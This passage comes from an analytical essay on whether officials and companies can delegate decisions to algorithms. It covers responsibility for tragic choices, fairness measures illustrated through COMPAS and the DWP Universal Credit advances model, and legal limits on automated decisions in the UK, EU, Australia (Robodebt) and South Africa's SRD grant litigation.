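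Susienka also objects that predictions treat people as members of a group, and claims that we can learn nothing about an individual case from a probability. That claim is too strong, because doctors use survival rates to advise individual patients and give better advice as a result. Her argument about recognition doesn't need that claim, but it does depend on how much recognition people get from human decision-makers. A claimant gets very little from a caseworker who spends seven minutes on her file. She might get more from an agency that automated the simple cases and used the time saved to let officials meet the people whose cases were hard. When the decision is whether to take a child away from her parents, meeting someone who only announces the result is a poor substitute for meeting the person who decides.

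The third objection is that officials who stop making judgments would gradually lose practical wisdom, the ability to weigh the details of a situation well, and that new recruits might never acquire it. Aristotle thought that people acquire this wisdom by making judgments repeatedly. Susienka similarly argues that citizens may stop feeling responsible for their society if machines make its hard choices.

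Ordinary written rules can also take judgment away from decision-makers. Barry Schwartz and Kenneth Sharpe describe a man who robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun after he lost his job and panicked about feeding his family. Lois Forer, a Pennsylvania judge, gave him less than the minimum sentence that lawmakers had set. When a higher court insisted on the minimum, Forer imposed it and then resigned.

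Helping caseworkers develop their skill and character is a weak reason to give benefits claimants worse decisions. But claimants also need caseworkers to be skilled, because an agency whose staff can't judge a case won't notice when the algorithm fails and can't easily stop using it. Having caseworkers decide a random sample of files without seeing the algorithm's score would keep them in practice and make decisions only slightly worse overall.

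### The case for delegating tragic choices

People who make these objections usually assume that taking responsibility is good for the person who takes it. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, thinks that responsibility is sometimes a burden we should let machines remove. He calls a choice tragic when moral obligations conflict and something of moral importance is lost whatever the decision-maker does. Doctors faced such choices early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when they had more patients than ventilators.

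Danaher uses an argument from the philosopher Bernard Williams to explain why these conflicts persist after somebody has decided. Williams thought moral conflicts were like conflicting desires rather than conflicting beliefs. If I think I got married on a Friday and the calendar shows it was a Saturday, I drop the first belief. But if I want to spend the summer both in Aruba and in New York, choosing Aruba doesn't stop me wanting New York. Similarly, a doctor who gives the ventilator to one patient still feels that she has failed the other.

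Danaher says people cope with tragic choices in three ways. They can convince themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, which he calls illusionism. They can take responsibility and live with the guilt, but then other people may blame them for a choice that had no right answer. Or they can delegate the choice, which usually moves the distress to somebody else. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatic material so that its users don't have to. A machine can take over such a choice without suffering, but Danaher thinks people get the full benefit only if they accept that nobody is responsible for the outcome and stop looking for someone to blame.

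Danaher limits his argument to tragic choices in which people have good reason to trust the system and to believe that it takes the conflicting values into account. He admits that people who delegate too often may lose their capacity for moral judgment. He also admits that unscrupulous people could call a choice tragic to escape responsibility for it, so he wants an open discussion before anyone delegates. He suggests that if a system causes serious and unexpected harm, a social insurance fund could compensate the victims without making any individual liable.

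Critics reply that the people who choose the machine remain responsible. In an example that Danaher adapts from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, a hospital's managers let a machine divide the budget between treatments. They would have been responsible for dividing it themselves, so it is hard to see why using a machine should relieve them of that responsibility. Danaher answers that deciding to delegate can be blameless even when the resulting choice is tragic, just as two farmers can sensibly ask an arbitrator to divide a field. He adds that it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice.

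His argument is persuasive about blame. A doctor shouldn't have to defend herself for years because she had one ventilator and two dying patients. But the families can still reasonably ask why the hospital put age ahead of order of arrival, or the other way round. Somebody has to set the machine's target and weights, so people in a meeting room make much of the tragic choice that doctors would otherwise make on the ward.

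Danaher recognises that algorithms can make such trade-offs more explicit, but replies that designers can also keep them vague, which is sometimes better because it spares people from having to confront them. This is the weakest part of his case, because although vagueness may comfort the hospital's managers, it would prevent a family from finding out whether the system had counted their father's disability against him.

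Most of what Danaher wants is possible without a responsibility gap. A hospital board can adopt a triage rule, publish the reasons and answer for it, so that the doctor on duty doesn't have to choose between two patients. The board members will carry some of the burden, but they can share it, take advice and decide when there is no emergency. The board could use an algorithm to apply the rule, or a lottery when the patients' claims are equally strong.

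### Whether a signature is enough

An agency could have an official sign each delegated decision so that somebody answers for it. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) explain why the choice of official matters. They use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost because people treat a machine as if it could be responsible. They argue that ethics sinks result from decisions about how to design the technology and the institution, so people can use AI without creating them.

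Schmitz and Bryson argue that only humans can be responsible in a bureaucracy, because accountability works through reward and punishment. Officials care about their jobs, their freedom and their standing with other people, but an operator can erase or reset whatever a machine seems to care about. They see calling the deletion of a program punishment as no more useful than saying that swatting a fly holds it responsible.

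Their framework has three requirements:

- Clear and just lines of accountability must lead to humans.
- People must be able to verify that the system's outputs are correct and appropriate.
- An agency should introduce AI only where it doesn't weaken the agency's ability to carry out the law legitimately or to provide long-term stability, which they call stewardship.

In a fair system, the person who answers for a decision has both discretion over it and something to lose. A person in a moral crumple zone takes the blame without having had that discretion. The stewardship requirement partly reflects the value of having many officials with different consciences, some of whom will question or report a bad instruction. An agency that replaces them all with one system loses that protection, even if a director takes responsibility for everything the system does.

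Schmitz and Bryson are too optimistic about verification. They argue that people can check a system's outputs without understanding its inner workings, and give the example of an AI that highlights discrepancies between two documents. A caseworker can check those by reading the documents, but she can't check a fraud score by reading the claimant's file, because the file doesn't show whether the claimant is honest. Only the director can order the sample investigations that would show how often the score is right. It would therefore be fair to hold the caseworker accountable for the facts in the file and the director for the accuracy of the score.

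Walton argues that an organisation can have a clear line of accountability and still fail to make a decision of its own. The firm in his example knows who approved each shortlist, and the recruiter could have rejected any of them. But nobody at the firm judged whether its definition of a high performer was the right standard for the job. Walton says the decision lacks an author, which he distinguishes from a lack of control. Authorship requires somebody to have exercised judgment about the values behind the decision, and being willing to endorse them when asked isn't enough.

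He lists five points at which people can easily skip that judgment. The two benefit agencies would handle them differently:

| Point of judgment | First agency | Second agency |
|---|---|---|
| **The ends the system serves** | The director chooses to look for fraud | Nobody has reconsidered them since the purchase |
| **The standards for its outputs** | The director sets the threshold at 80 | Caseworkers were told only to consider the score |
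| **Verification** | The director, at the annual review | Nobody |
| **Acceptance into action** | The director's resolution, unless a caseworker records a reason to pull the claim | Caseworkers approve the score without reading the file |
| **The final form of the decision** | The investigator who signs the findings | The caseworker whose name is on the letter |

Walton discloses that he founded Surmado, which builds AI systems for small businesses. He therefore has an interest in the view that firms can keep using AI if they add the right kind of human judgment, but he also applies his criticism to his own company's work.

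His standard can seem excessive when the system is right. Walton describes software that sorts customer complaints by how likely they are to escalate, using a definition that nobody disputes. He thinks an operator who accepts its order without thinking has authored nothing, even though the order is correct. Little seems wrong with what she does, and making her reconsider the definition for every complaint would defeat the purpose of the software. Walton does allow someone more senior to make the judgment, as long as that person decides that the software's standard suits this use. One careful decision when the agency adopts the system, repeated when circumstances change, should normally be enough.

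An official's signature on an individual case is meaningful only if she could realistically have refused to sign. She needs the authority to refuse, enough time to find a reason to, and information that doesn't come from the algorithm. An agency can check this from its records. If an audit finds that 4 per cent of rejected applications were wrongly rejected, an official who has signed 1,000 rejections without sending any back has probably approved about 40 mistakes. The agency should either give her the time and information to catch some of these mistakes or replace her name on the letters with the director's.

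## How the errors fall on different people

An audit that finds 4 per cent of rejections wrong doesn't show who was wrongly rejected. The mistakes could fall evenly on all applicants or mostly on people over 55, and the audit would report the same figure. Frimpong's fourth principle, justice, depends partly on how the errors are distributed. Statisticians can measure this in several ways, but a decision-maker who equalizes one measure between groups will often make another unequal.

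### Measures of fairness

Suppose a court uses a score to predict which defendants will reoffend, and labels everyone above a threshold as high-risk. The score is calibrated if defendants with the same score reoffend at the same rate, whatever group they belong to. For example, if 60 per cent of the men who score 7 reoffend, 60 per cent of the women who score 7 must too. Precision is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend.

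The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who are labeled high-risk, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who are not. A judge who sees a high-risk label mostly needs to know its precision, the chance that the label is right. A defendant who won't reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these measures are tied together by the base rate, which is how common reoffending is in a group:

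false positive rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m).

Here b is the base rate, v is the precision and m is the false negative rate. Suppose two groups of 1,000 defendants have base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, and both have a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Reoffend** | 500 | 300 |
| **Reoffenders with a high-risk label (60%)** | 300 | 180 |
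| **Everyone with a high-risk label** | 500 | 300 |
| **Non-reoffenders with a high-risk label** | 200 of 500 | 120 of 700 |
| **False positive rate** | 40% | 17% |

The labels are equally reliable in both groups, and the court identifies the same share of reoffenders in each. But someone who would not have reoffended is more than twice as likely to get the label in group A as in group B.

The court could raise the threshold for group A until the false positive rates matched. It would then miss more of group A's reoffenders and treat two people with the same risk differently because of their group. If the precision stayed at 0.6, the false negative rate in group A would have to rise from 40 to 74 per cent. The conflict disappears if the base rates are the same or the court labels everyone correctly, but neither is likely. At about the same time, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar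 result without using a threshold, showing that a calibrated score generally can't also give both groups the same average score among non-reoffenders and the same average score among reoffenders.

### The COMPAS dispute

Researchers worked out these results while arguing about COMPAS. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that the score was biased against black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how its journalists matched scores from Broward County, Florida, with later criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and a medium or high score as a prediction of it.

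| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| **Base rate** | 51% | 39% |
| **Precision** | 63% | 59% |
| **False positive rate** | 45% | 23% |
| **False negative rate** | 28% | 48% |

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the score was fair because its precision was about the same for both groups. ProPublica answered that the score looked fair to the judges who used it, but very different to defendants wrongly classified as future criminals.

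Both sides' figures were broadly right. By Chouldechova's equation, white defendants would have had a false positive rate of 38 per cent instead of 23 if their base rate had matched that of black defendants and their precision and false negative rate had stayed the same. Most of the gap that ProPublica found therefore follows from the difference in base rates, and Northpointe could not have removed it without making some other measure less equal.

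*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building the dataset had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. It matters more for Northpointe's defence, because if those two rates stay the same, correcting the reoffending rate lowers the overall precision, the share of people with a medium or high score who were arrested again, from 61 to about 52 per cent.

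Which equality to give up depends on what happens to people labelled high-risk. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives them longer sentences. If the label added a year, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants. If the label led to drug treatment instead, a false positive would do little harm, and the court should worry more about leaving out people who needed it.

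When a high-risk label leads to jail, there is a strong case for equalizing false positive rates across racial groups, because those errors fall on people who would have done nothing wrong. But a court that raised the threshold for black defendants would also release more people who go on to reoffend, and some of their victims would probably be black too. The court can avoid part of this dilemma by making false positives less harmful. The equation limits only how often each error happens, and a wrongly labelled defendant loses much less if he gets reminders about his court date than if he spends three months in a cell.

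### The Universal Credit advances model

New claimants of Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance to live on until their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learned model to score these requests for fraud risk and refer the high-risk ones to an official, who approves or declines them. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. For each group, it reports how often the model referred requests and how often those referrals were correct, both as ratios to the rates for a comparison group. The second ratio is called relative precision.

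| Group | Comparison group | Referrals | Correct referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aged 16–24** | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| **Aged 55–65** | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| **Non-UK nationals** | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| **Couples** | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| **Reported an illness** | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The result for non-UK nationals resembles the COMPAS dispute. Their referrals were about as likely to be correct as those of UK nationals, so the model passes Northpointe's test. But if nearly all requests in both groups are honest, an honest non-UK national was about 2.3 times as likely to be referred as an honest UK national. The model did badly on both measures for people aged 55 to 65, referring them far more often and being right less often when it did. DWP acknowledged that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups and said it would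 retrain the model.

DWP treats a result as good if both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1. The figures for couples show why this is a poor test. Suppose the model refers 100 of every 1,000 requests from single claimants and is wrong about 50 of them. It would then refer 83 of every 1,000 requests from couples and be wrong about 73 of them. Couples would be less likely to be referred but more likely to be referred wrongly. DWP published only the ratios, so these counts are illustrative, but couples would face wrong referrals at a higher rate whenever the model is right about more than 21 per cent of the single claimants it refers.

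A referral also counts as correct whenever the official declines the request, so an honest claimant who couldn't produce the right document would count as a correctly identified fraudster.

The department has some good safeguards. It mixes high-risk requests with a random sample of low-risk ones, and doesn't tell officials the score or whether the model made the referral. When officials approve a high-risk request, the typical delay is one day, which is a small harm but still matters to someone with no money for food.

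The model has also saved little money. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that it directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that officials rejected. DWP credits its wider set of controls with preventing much more fraud than that. The extra referrals of non-UK nationals would be easier to defend if the model saved more.

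In August 2026 the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed an inquiry into the model. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says DWP had assured the IMA that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. But a model can refer more foreign nationals without using nationality, for instance if it gives weight to a short address history. DWP's figures group EU citizens with other foreign nationals. EU citizens may well fare better than the rest of that group, but a list of the model's inputs can't establish that.

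DWP measured only age among the nine characteristics protected by British equality law, because too few of the claimants it referred had answered its optional questions about the others. Amnesty International told Parliament that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination", according to Trendall. DWP could reduce the problem by surveying a random sample of claimants and keeping the answers from the officials who decide their cases.

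Members of Parliament have had trouble getting more figures. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records an October question about how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and the results for each protected group. The minister replied that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates. In November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose existing claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Because the model chooses whom to review, one group could face far more reviews than another even if staff decide every review fairly.

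### Inequality in the records

The Advances model was trained on the results of past requests. If officials used to check some groups more closely than others, they will have found a larger share of the fraud in those groups, and the model may learn to flag their requests more often.

Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 500 people, and 100 people in each commit a drug offence. Police arrest 60 of them in the first neighbourhood and 30 in the second, where they patrol less. A score that predicts arrest will rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, although offending is equally common in both. None of the fairness measures would reveal the problem, because they all use the same arrests to decide who reoffended. For the same reason, the COMPAS figures can't show how much of the difference between 51 and 39 per cent comes from policing rather than behaviour.

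A benefit agency can reduce this problem by investigating some claims at random, but the police can't investigate people at random to find out who has committed a crime.

Even perfect records may reflect past injustice. If employers have refused someone good jobs for years, she may really be more likely to miss a loan payment. A lender who charges her more for that risk has predicted correctly but made it harder for her to recover. Better data won't settle whether the lender should do that.

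### Who can afford to object

Appeals can leave two groups with unequal error rates even when the original rates were equal. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 100 claimants with some savings and 100 with none. Sixty of the first group appeal and win, but only 20 of the second do, because the rest can't give up a day's pay or wait three months for a hearing. That leaves 40 wrong refusals in the first group and 80 in the second.

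An agency that measures its mistakes by successful appeals will count 60 in the first group and 20 in the second, and may conclude that it treats its poorest claimants best. A model trained on these records will predict that refusing people without savings is usually correct. The agency should instead recheck a random sample of refusals, whether or not anyone complained. When an appeal reveals a faulty record, it should also look for other claimants whose records have the same fault.

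People might not object to an algorithm if they don't know that the agency used one. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that people need this information to exercise their rights. DWP's safeguards make it hard to provide, because an official who doesn't know that the model referred a request can't tell the claimant. The department's software could add the information to the letter after the official has decided.

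### One rule for everyone

A caseworker with an unfair habit affects only the claimants whose files she handles, and they may get someone else next time. The Advances model scores almost a million requests a year, according to *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a report by the British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. Applying the same rule to everyone is fairer than making the outcome depend on which caseworker a claimant gets, but it also exposes every claimant to the rule's mistakes.

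Suppose an agency reviews every claimant once a year and wrongly investigates 5 per cent of the honest ones. If the mistakes are random, about 40 per cent of honest claimants will be wrongly investigated at least once in ten years, and few will be investigated more than twice. If the agency chooses whom to investigate using a score based on facts that never change, the same 5 per cent will be investigated every year. The total number of mistakes is the same, but the second pattern is much crueller. It is also easier to fix, since the agency can stop reinvestigating people it has already cleared unless something new turns up.

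Many employers may buy the same hiring tool. Suppose each of five employers wrongly rejects 30 per cent of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, only about 2 in every 1,000 suitable applicants will be rejected by all five. If all five use the same tool with the same settings, 300 in every 1,000 will be. In 2022 the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued that an arbitrary algorithm becomes a moral problem when it is shared in this way. An employer's odd preference does an applicant little harm if she can apply elsewhere, but it can keep her out of a whole line of work if other employers share it.

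Many real employers share the same prejudices, so their mistakes are not independent, but some discriminate more than others. In a study reported in 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the replies that applicants lost by having distinctively black names. A shared tool could reduce discrimination at those companies and increase it at the others. Employers have their own reason to be careful about sharing an algorithm. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that doing so can lead a group of employers to make worse hires overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own method.

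### What people consider fair

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) studied how people judge automated decisions. They showed 19 people in a small British city fictional cases in which a computer had, for example, refused someone a loan, denied them a promotion or frozen their bank account. The participants thought aloud as they rated whether the process was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome.

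Several participants disliked judging an individual by statistics about other people, including the one whose remark gave the paper its title. Some were more comfortable with predictions based on a person's own past conduct, such as a failure to repay debts. They also cared whether the person could have acted differently. One said, "You don't choose where you're born." Error rates don't capture this concern, because a score based on birthplace and a score based on unpaid debts could have identical error rates in every group, and these participants would still have reason to prefer the second.

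The researchers then tested four kinds of explanation online, including a list of the facts that counted most, the changes that would have reversed the decision, and a similar past case. The kind of explanation made a difference mainly when people could compare several. The 325 participants who saw at most one kind responded much more to the case itself than to the explanation. A claimant normally gets only one letter, so changing the explanation in it may do little to make a refusal seem fairer.

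Binns and colleagues included no cases in which a person made the decision, so their study can't show that people think algorithms are less fair than officials. Every case also ended badly for the fictional person in it. And people can be wrong about whether they were treated fairly. For example, a claimant who gets a polite letter with a false explanation may be satisfied.

### Comparison with human decisions

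Officials and employers treat people unequally even when they don't use algorithms. In a 2004 study by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, fictitious résumés with typically white names received about 50 per cent more replies than similar ones with typically black names. New York judges released white defendants more often than black defendants, and in 2022 David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull estimated that about two-thirds of that difference remained among defendants who posed the same risk.

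Arnold and colleagues could make that estimate only because the courts assign cases to judges almost at random. Algorithms are easier to test, because an agency can run one on pairs of files that differ in one detail, while a judge given both files would remember the first. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and two co-authors argued in 2018 that algorithms can therefore make discrimination easier to detect and correct.

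ImpactPro, an American health score, predicted the cost of patients' care instead of their medical needs. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system had spent less on them. Removing the disparity would have raised the black share of patients who got extra help from about 18 to 47 per cent. The researchers then worked with the developer to change what the score predicted, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent.

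They could do this because they had medical records that measured illness separately from cost, they knew the patients' race, and the developer was willing to change the product. The argument is much weaker without these advantages. ProPublica could examine COMPAS because Florida has strong open-records laws, but it could check the scores only against arrests. DWP found a disparity by age but can't look for one by race. Amsterdam was willing to change its welfare fraud model, but after it corrected one bias, a live trial revealed others.

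If judges in Broward County had made even more lopsided mistakes without COMPAS, the score would have been an improvement despite its false positive rates, but ProPublica's figures don't show whether they had. DWP has better data, because its officials already decide a random sample of low-risk requests without knowing that the requests come from that sample. If DWP published those decisions by age and nationality, along with the number of referrals, anyone could estimate the false positive rates, which its ratios don't show.

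## What the law lets officials and companies delegate

Officials generally have only the powers the law gives them, and a statute usually gives a power to a particular person or body. If a statute says that the director may suspend a payment, the director has to make that decision or delegate it to someone the law permits. An agency may therefore have no legal power to let an algorithm decide, even if it publishes all of the algorithm's error rates.

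### Powers that belong to a named official

English judges relaxed this rule for ministers, who could not personally make every decision that statutes assign to them. In 1943 the Court of Appeal upheld a wartime order requisitioning a factory from a food company called Carltona, although a civil servant had acted in the minister's name. The court reasoned that the minister would answer to Parliament for what the civil servant did. Ministers must still make some decisions personally. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s, because a junior minister had made the order detaining him and the law required the Secretary of State to consider it personally.

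An official who holds a power must use judgment in exercising it. Lawyers say that officials fetter their discretion if they apply a rule so mechanically that they won't consider an exception. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders and asked the government for an investment grant. The ministry refused because the cylinders cost about £20 each and its policy was to pay nothing for items under £25. The House of Lords upheld the refusal in 1970, holding that officials can follow a rule as long as they are willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

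Officials can't let an outsider decide for them. In 1970, a court overturned a planning minister's refusal to allow a gravel pit because he turned down every such request that the agriculture minister objected to.

Judges made these rules for people, and they are hard to apply to algorithms. An algorithm that only adds up figures is a tool like a calculator, but it is unclear whether the reasoning in the Carltona case, which concerned civil servants, covers an algorithm that decides cases. For the first benefit agency, it seems best to treat the threshold of 80 as a policy that the director has adopted. The policy is probably lawful if caseworkers may pull a claim for any relevant reason, but harder to defend if the resolution limits them to a closed list of reasons. The second agency's caseworkers are more like the planning minister, because they approve whatever the score suggests.

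In 2018 an Australian court had to decide whether a computer-generated letter contained a decision. A tax officer had entered details into a template, and the resulting letter told a taxpayer called Pintarich that he could settle his debt with a lump sum, which he paid. The tax office then said the letter was a mistake and asked for more interest. Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office that it had made no decision to waive the interest, because a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion in their mind. The third thought the legal meaning of "decision" had to adapt to automation. His view seems fairer, since the majority's view allows an agency to disown a letter someone has relied on if nobody at the agency thought about what it said.

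Legislators can settle who made an automated decision by writing into law that a computer's decision counts as the responsible official's. Australia's social security law has such a clause, but the clause can't make an unlawful formula lawful.

### Robodebt

From 2015, Australia's government used automated data-matching to recover supposed overpayments of benefits, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. It compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips or other proof, the software divided the annual income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

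A student who earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months while earning nothing, would average A$500 a fortnight over the year. She would therefore appear to have hidden A$6,500 of earnings during her 13 fortnights on benefits. But the law based her entitlement on what she actually earned in each fortnight, which an average can't establish. The government conceded in a 2019 Federal Court case that it could not base a debt on averaging alone.

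*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, a paper by Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) on how states should use and control digital systems, uses Robodebt as an example of nominal oversight. The government gradually removed human review of the debt notices, hundreds of thousands of debts were unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. Restoring the reviewers would have helped only if they had asked for payslips or questioned the averaging, because an official who divided the same income by 26 by hand would have raised the same unlawful debt.

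The Royal Commission recommended in 2023 that Australia create a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, and the Attorney-General's Department published a consultation paper on such a framework in November 2024. The commission also wanted agencies to let independent experts examine their business rules and algorithms. For a scheme like Robodebt, this examination would probably be more useful than a right to human review, because a lawyer who read the averaging rule could have found the fault before the first letter went out.

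### Decisions made solely by computer

*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that, since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK's data protection law has required safeguards for significant decisions that use personal data and are based solely on automated processing. The person affected has the right to be given information about the decision, to make representations, to get a human to intervene and to contest the outcome. The older rules, inherited from the European Union, generally prohibited such decisions, with exceptions. The new rules generally permit them with safeguards, but keep tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records.

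A decision falls outside Article 22C if a person had meaningful involvement in it. The second agency's caseworkers would not meet that standard, but a claimant would struggle to prove this from a letter with a caseworker's name on it.

The European Union's highest court dealt with a similar problem in December 2023. A German lender had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring company. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that only the lender had made a decision.

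The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to explain the refusal properly. SCHUFA could have said that it hadn't decided anything, and the lender couldn't have explained a score it hadn't calculated. A company in SCHUFA's position must therefore qualify for one of the exceptions in EU law, such as the person's explicit consent or a national law that permits the scoring.

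In effect, the court cared more about real authority than formal authority. It didn't say how much a lender must rely on the score for that reliance to count as strong. A regulator could measure a lender's reliance by hiding the score from it on a random sample of applications.

In February 2025 the same court ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The Wisconsin court in the Loomis case did not require this disclosure.

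### Officials who act on a recommendation

Many public algorithms leave the last step to an official. Huq argues that a duty from a 1976 case about grammar schools should apply to such decisions. Lord Diplock said in that case that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. A newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, wanted to keep grammar schools that the previous council had agreed to replace. It had little time to select pupils, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the plan unreasonable and ordered the council to replace the schools. He had not found out whether the council could select pupils without the teachers' help, and he lost in the House of Lords.

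Huq argues that if AI materially influences a decision, the public authority should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The extent of the inquiry would depend on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the system. A benefit agency, for example, might need to know how often its fraud score is wrong and whether anyone has tested it on claimants like its own.

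The duty to inquire is fairly weak. In a 2014 dispute over where to rebury Richard III, the High Court said that judges will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made, even if further inquiries would have been sensible. Huq reports that the legal scholar Paul Craig doubts this standard is sufficient for AI and suggests stricter review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because when an authority relies heavily on a system, information about the system's reliability becomes central to a rational decision.

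Under Huq's approach, a court would probably fault an agency that had never asked for an error rate, but it might not fault one that had accepted a flattering study from the supplier. A judge could easily find that a reasonable agency would have been satisfied with that study. Craig's stricter review is therefore better suited to decisions that can leave someone without money for food or rent.

English judges have already required this kind of inquiry under equality law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over live facial recognition, partly because the force had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of its training data confidential. The court found that understandable, but held that the secrecy didn't help the police meet their own "non-delegable" duty.

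### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

A South African court went further and struck down the automated checks themselves. The government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults the pandemic had left without support. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people living on less than R624 a month. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) calls it the country's first large grant programme to be fully digital.

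In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), the High Court described how the vetting worked. Applicants had to apply online, declare their income and answer questions about money they had received. Software then looked for them in government databases of tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and population records. It also checked with their banks, and anyone who had received more than R624 that month was refused. If the bank check and the databases conflicted, the bank check prevailed. Rejected applicants could appeal online but couldn't submit new evidence.

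Suppose a woman's brother sends her R700 to buy medicine for their mother. The bank check counts it as her income, so she loses the grant. The appeal form doesn't let her add a pharmacy receipt.

Commercial banks do the income checks under contract, according to May's *A peak behind South Africa's digitalised grants system* (2026). Even when a bank reports a deposit correctly, the result can still be wrong, because every deposit is treated as income.

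Judge Leonard Twala accepted that a huge grant programme needs protection against fraud, but said the protection had to be reasonable and fair. Both sides agreed that the databases were unreliable because nobody updated them regularly. The government argued that applicants should correct their own records, which he called absurd. He found that the bank checks ignored the reason for a deposit and the fact that some families share an account. SASSA, the agency that runs the grant, had called the checks a "blunt instrument" in its own reports. He concluded that the government kept using these methods to reduce the number of people it had to pay, and that this breached the constitutional rights to equality and social assistance.

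He declared both kinds of automated check invalid. He also ordered the government to accept applications at SASSA's offices, allow new evidence on appeal, and count only regular payments as income or support.

The judge's reasoning is strongest on the combination of crude checks and closed appeals. An agency can defend a rough first filter if people can easily correct its mistakes, but these applicants couldn't. His remedy is easier to attack, because he struck down bank verification altogether. The groups that brought the case had offered a narrower alternative, under which SASSA would have ignored the bank results until it fixed specific faults, such as counting transfers within a household twice. The judge's new definition of income would also have dealt with much of the problem if SASSA could apply it to bank records.

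The judgment is also inconsistent about discretion. Twala objected that the bank check automatically overrode the databases, but also that the rules gave officials unlimited discretion to resolve conflicts between the two. A rule requiring officials to ask the applicant about the conflict would probably avoid both problems.

Nobody knows exactly how many people the checks wrongly excluded. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when new regulations took effect in April 2022. Wits University's article links the fall to the digital process, but the same regulations also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, so automation can't account for all of it. A 2021 report cited in the case suggested that old employment data could cause the system to reject 35 per cent of eligible applicants, or about 4.5 million out of 13 million. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts,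 2026) reports that, in the court appeal, the groups cited a 33 per cent error rate in the databases and said that 99 per cent of appeals to the tribunal failed. Because those appeals exclude new evidence, the high failure rate more likely means that the tribunal saw the same faulty data again than that nearly all the original decisions were correct.

In March 2025, Twala gave the government permission to appeal, saying the case was complex and serious enough for a higher court (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). At the hearing on 25 August 2026, described by Damons (2026) in *South Africa*, the government's lawyer said that about 15 million people were on the system and that replacing automation with human processing would cause "administrative paralysis". One judge asked why people who couldn't afford a phone couldn't get help at SASSA's offices.

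According to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026), the Supreme Court of Appeal had still not ruled on the SRD grant by 25 November 2026. The government has extended the grant until March 2028, and the delay is also holding up the permanent income support policy meant to replace it.

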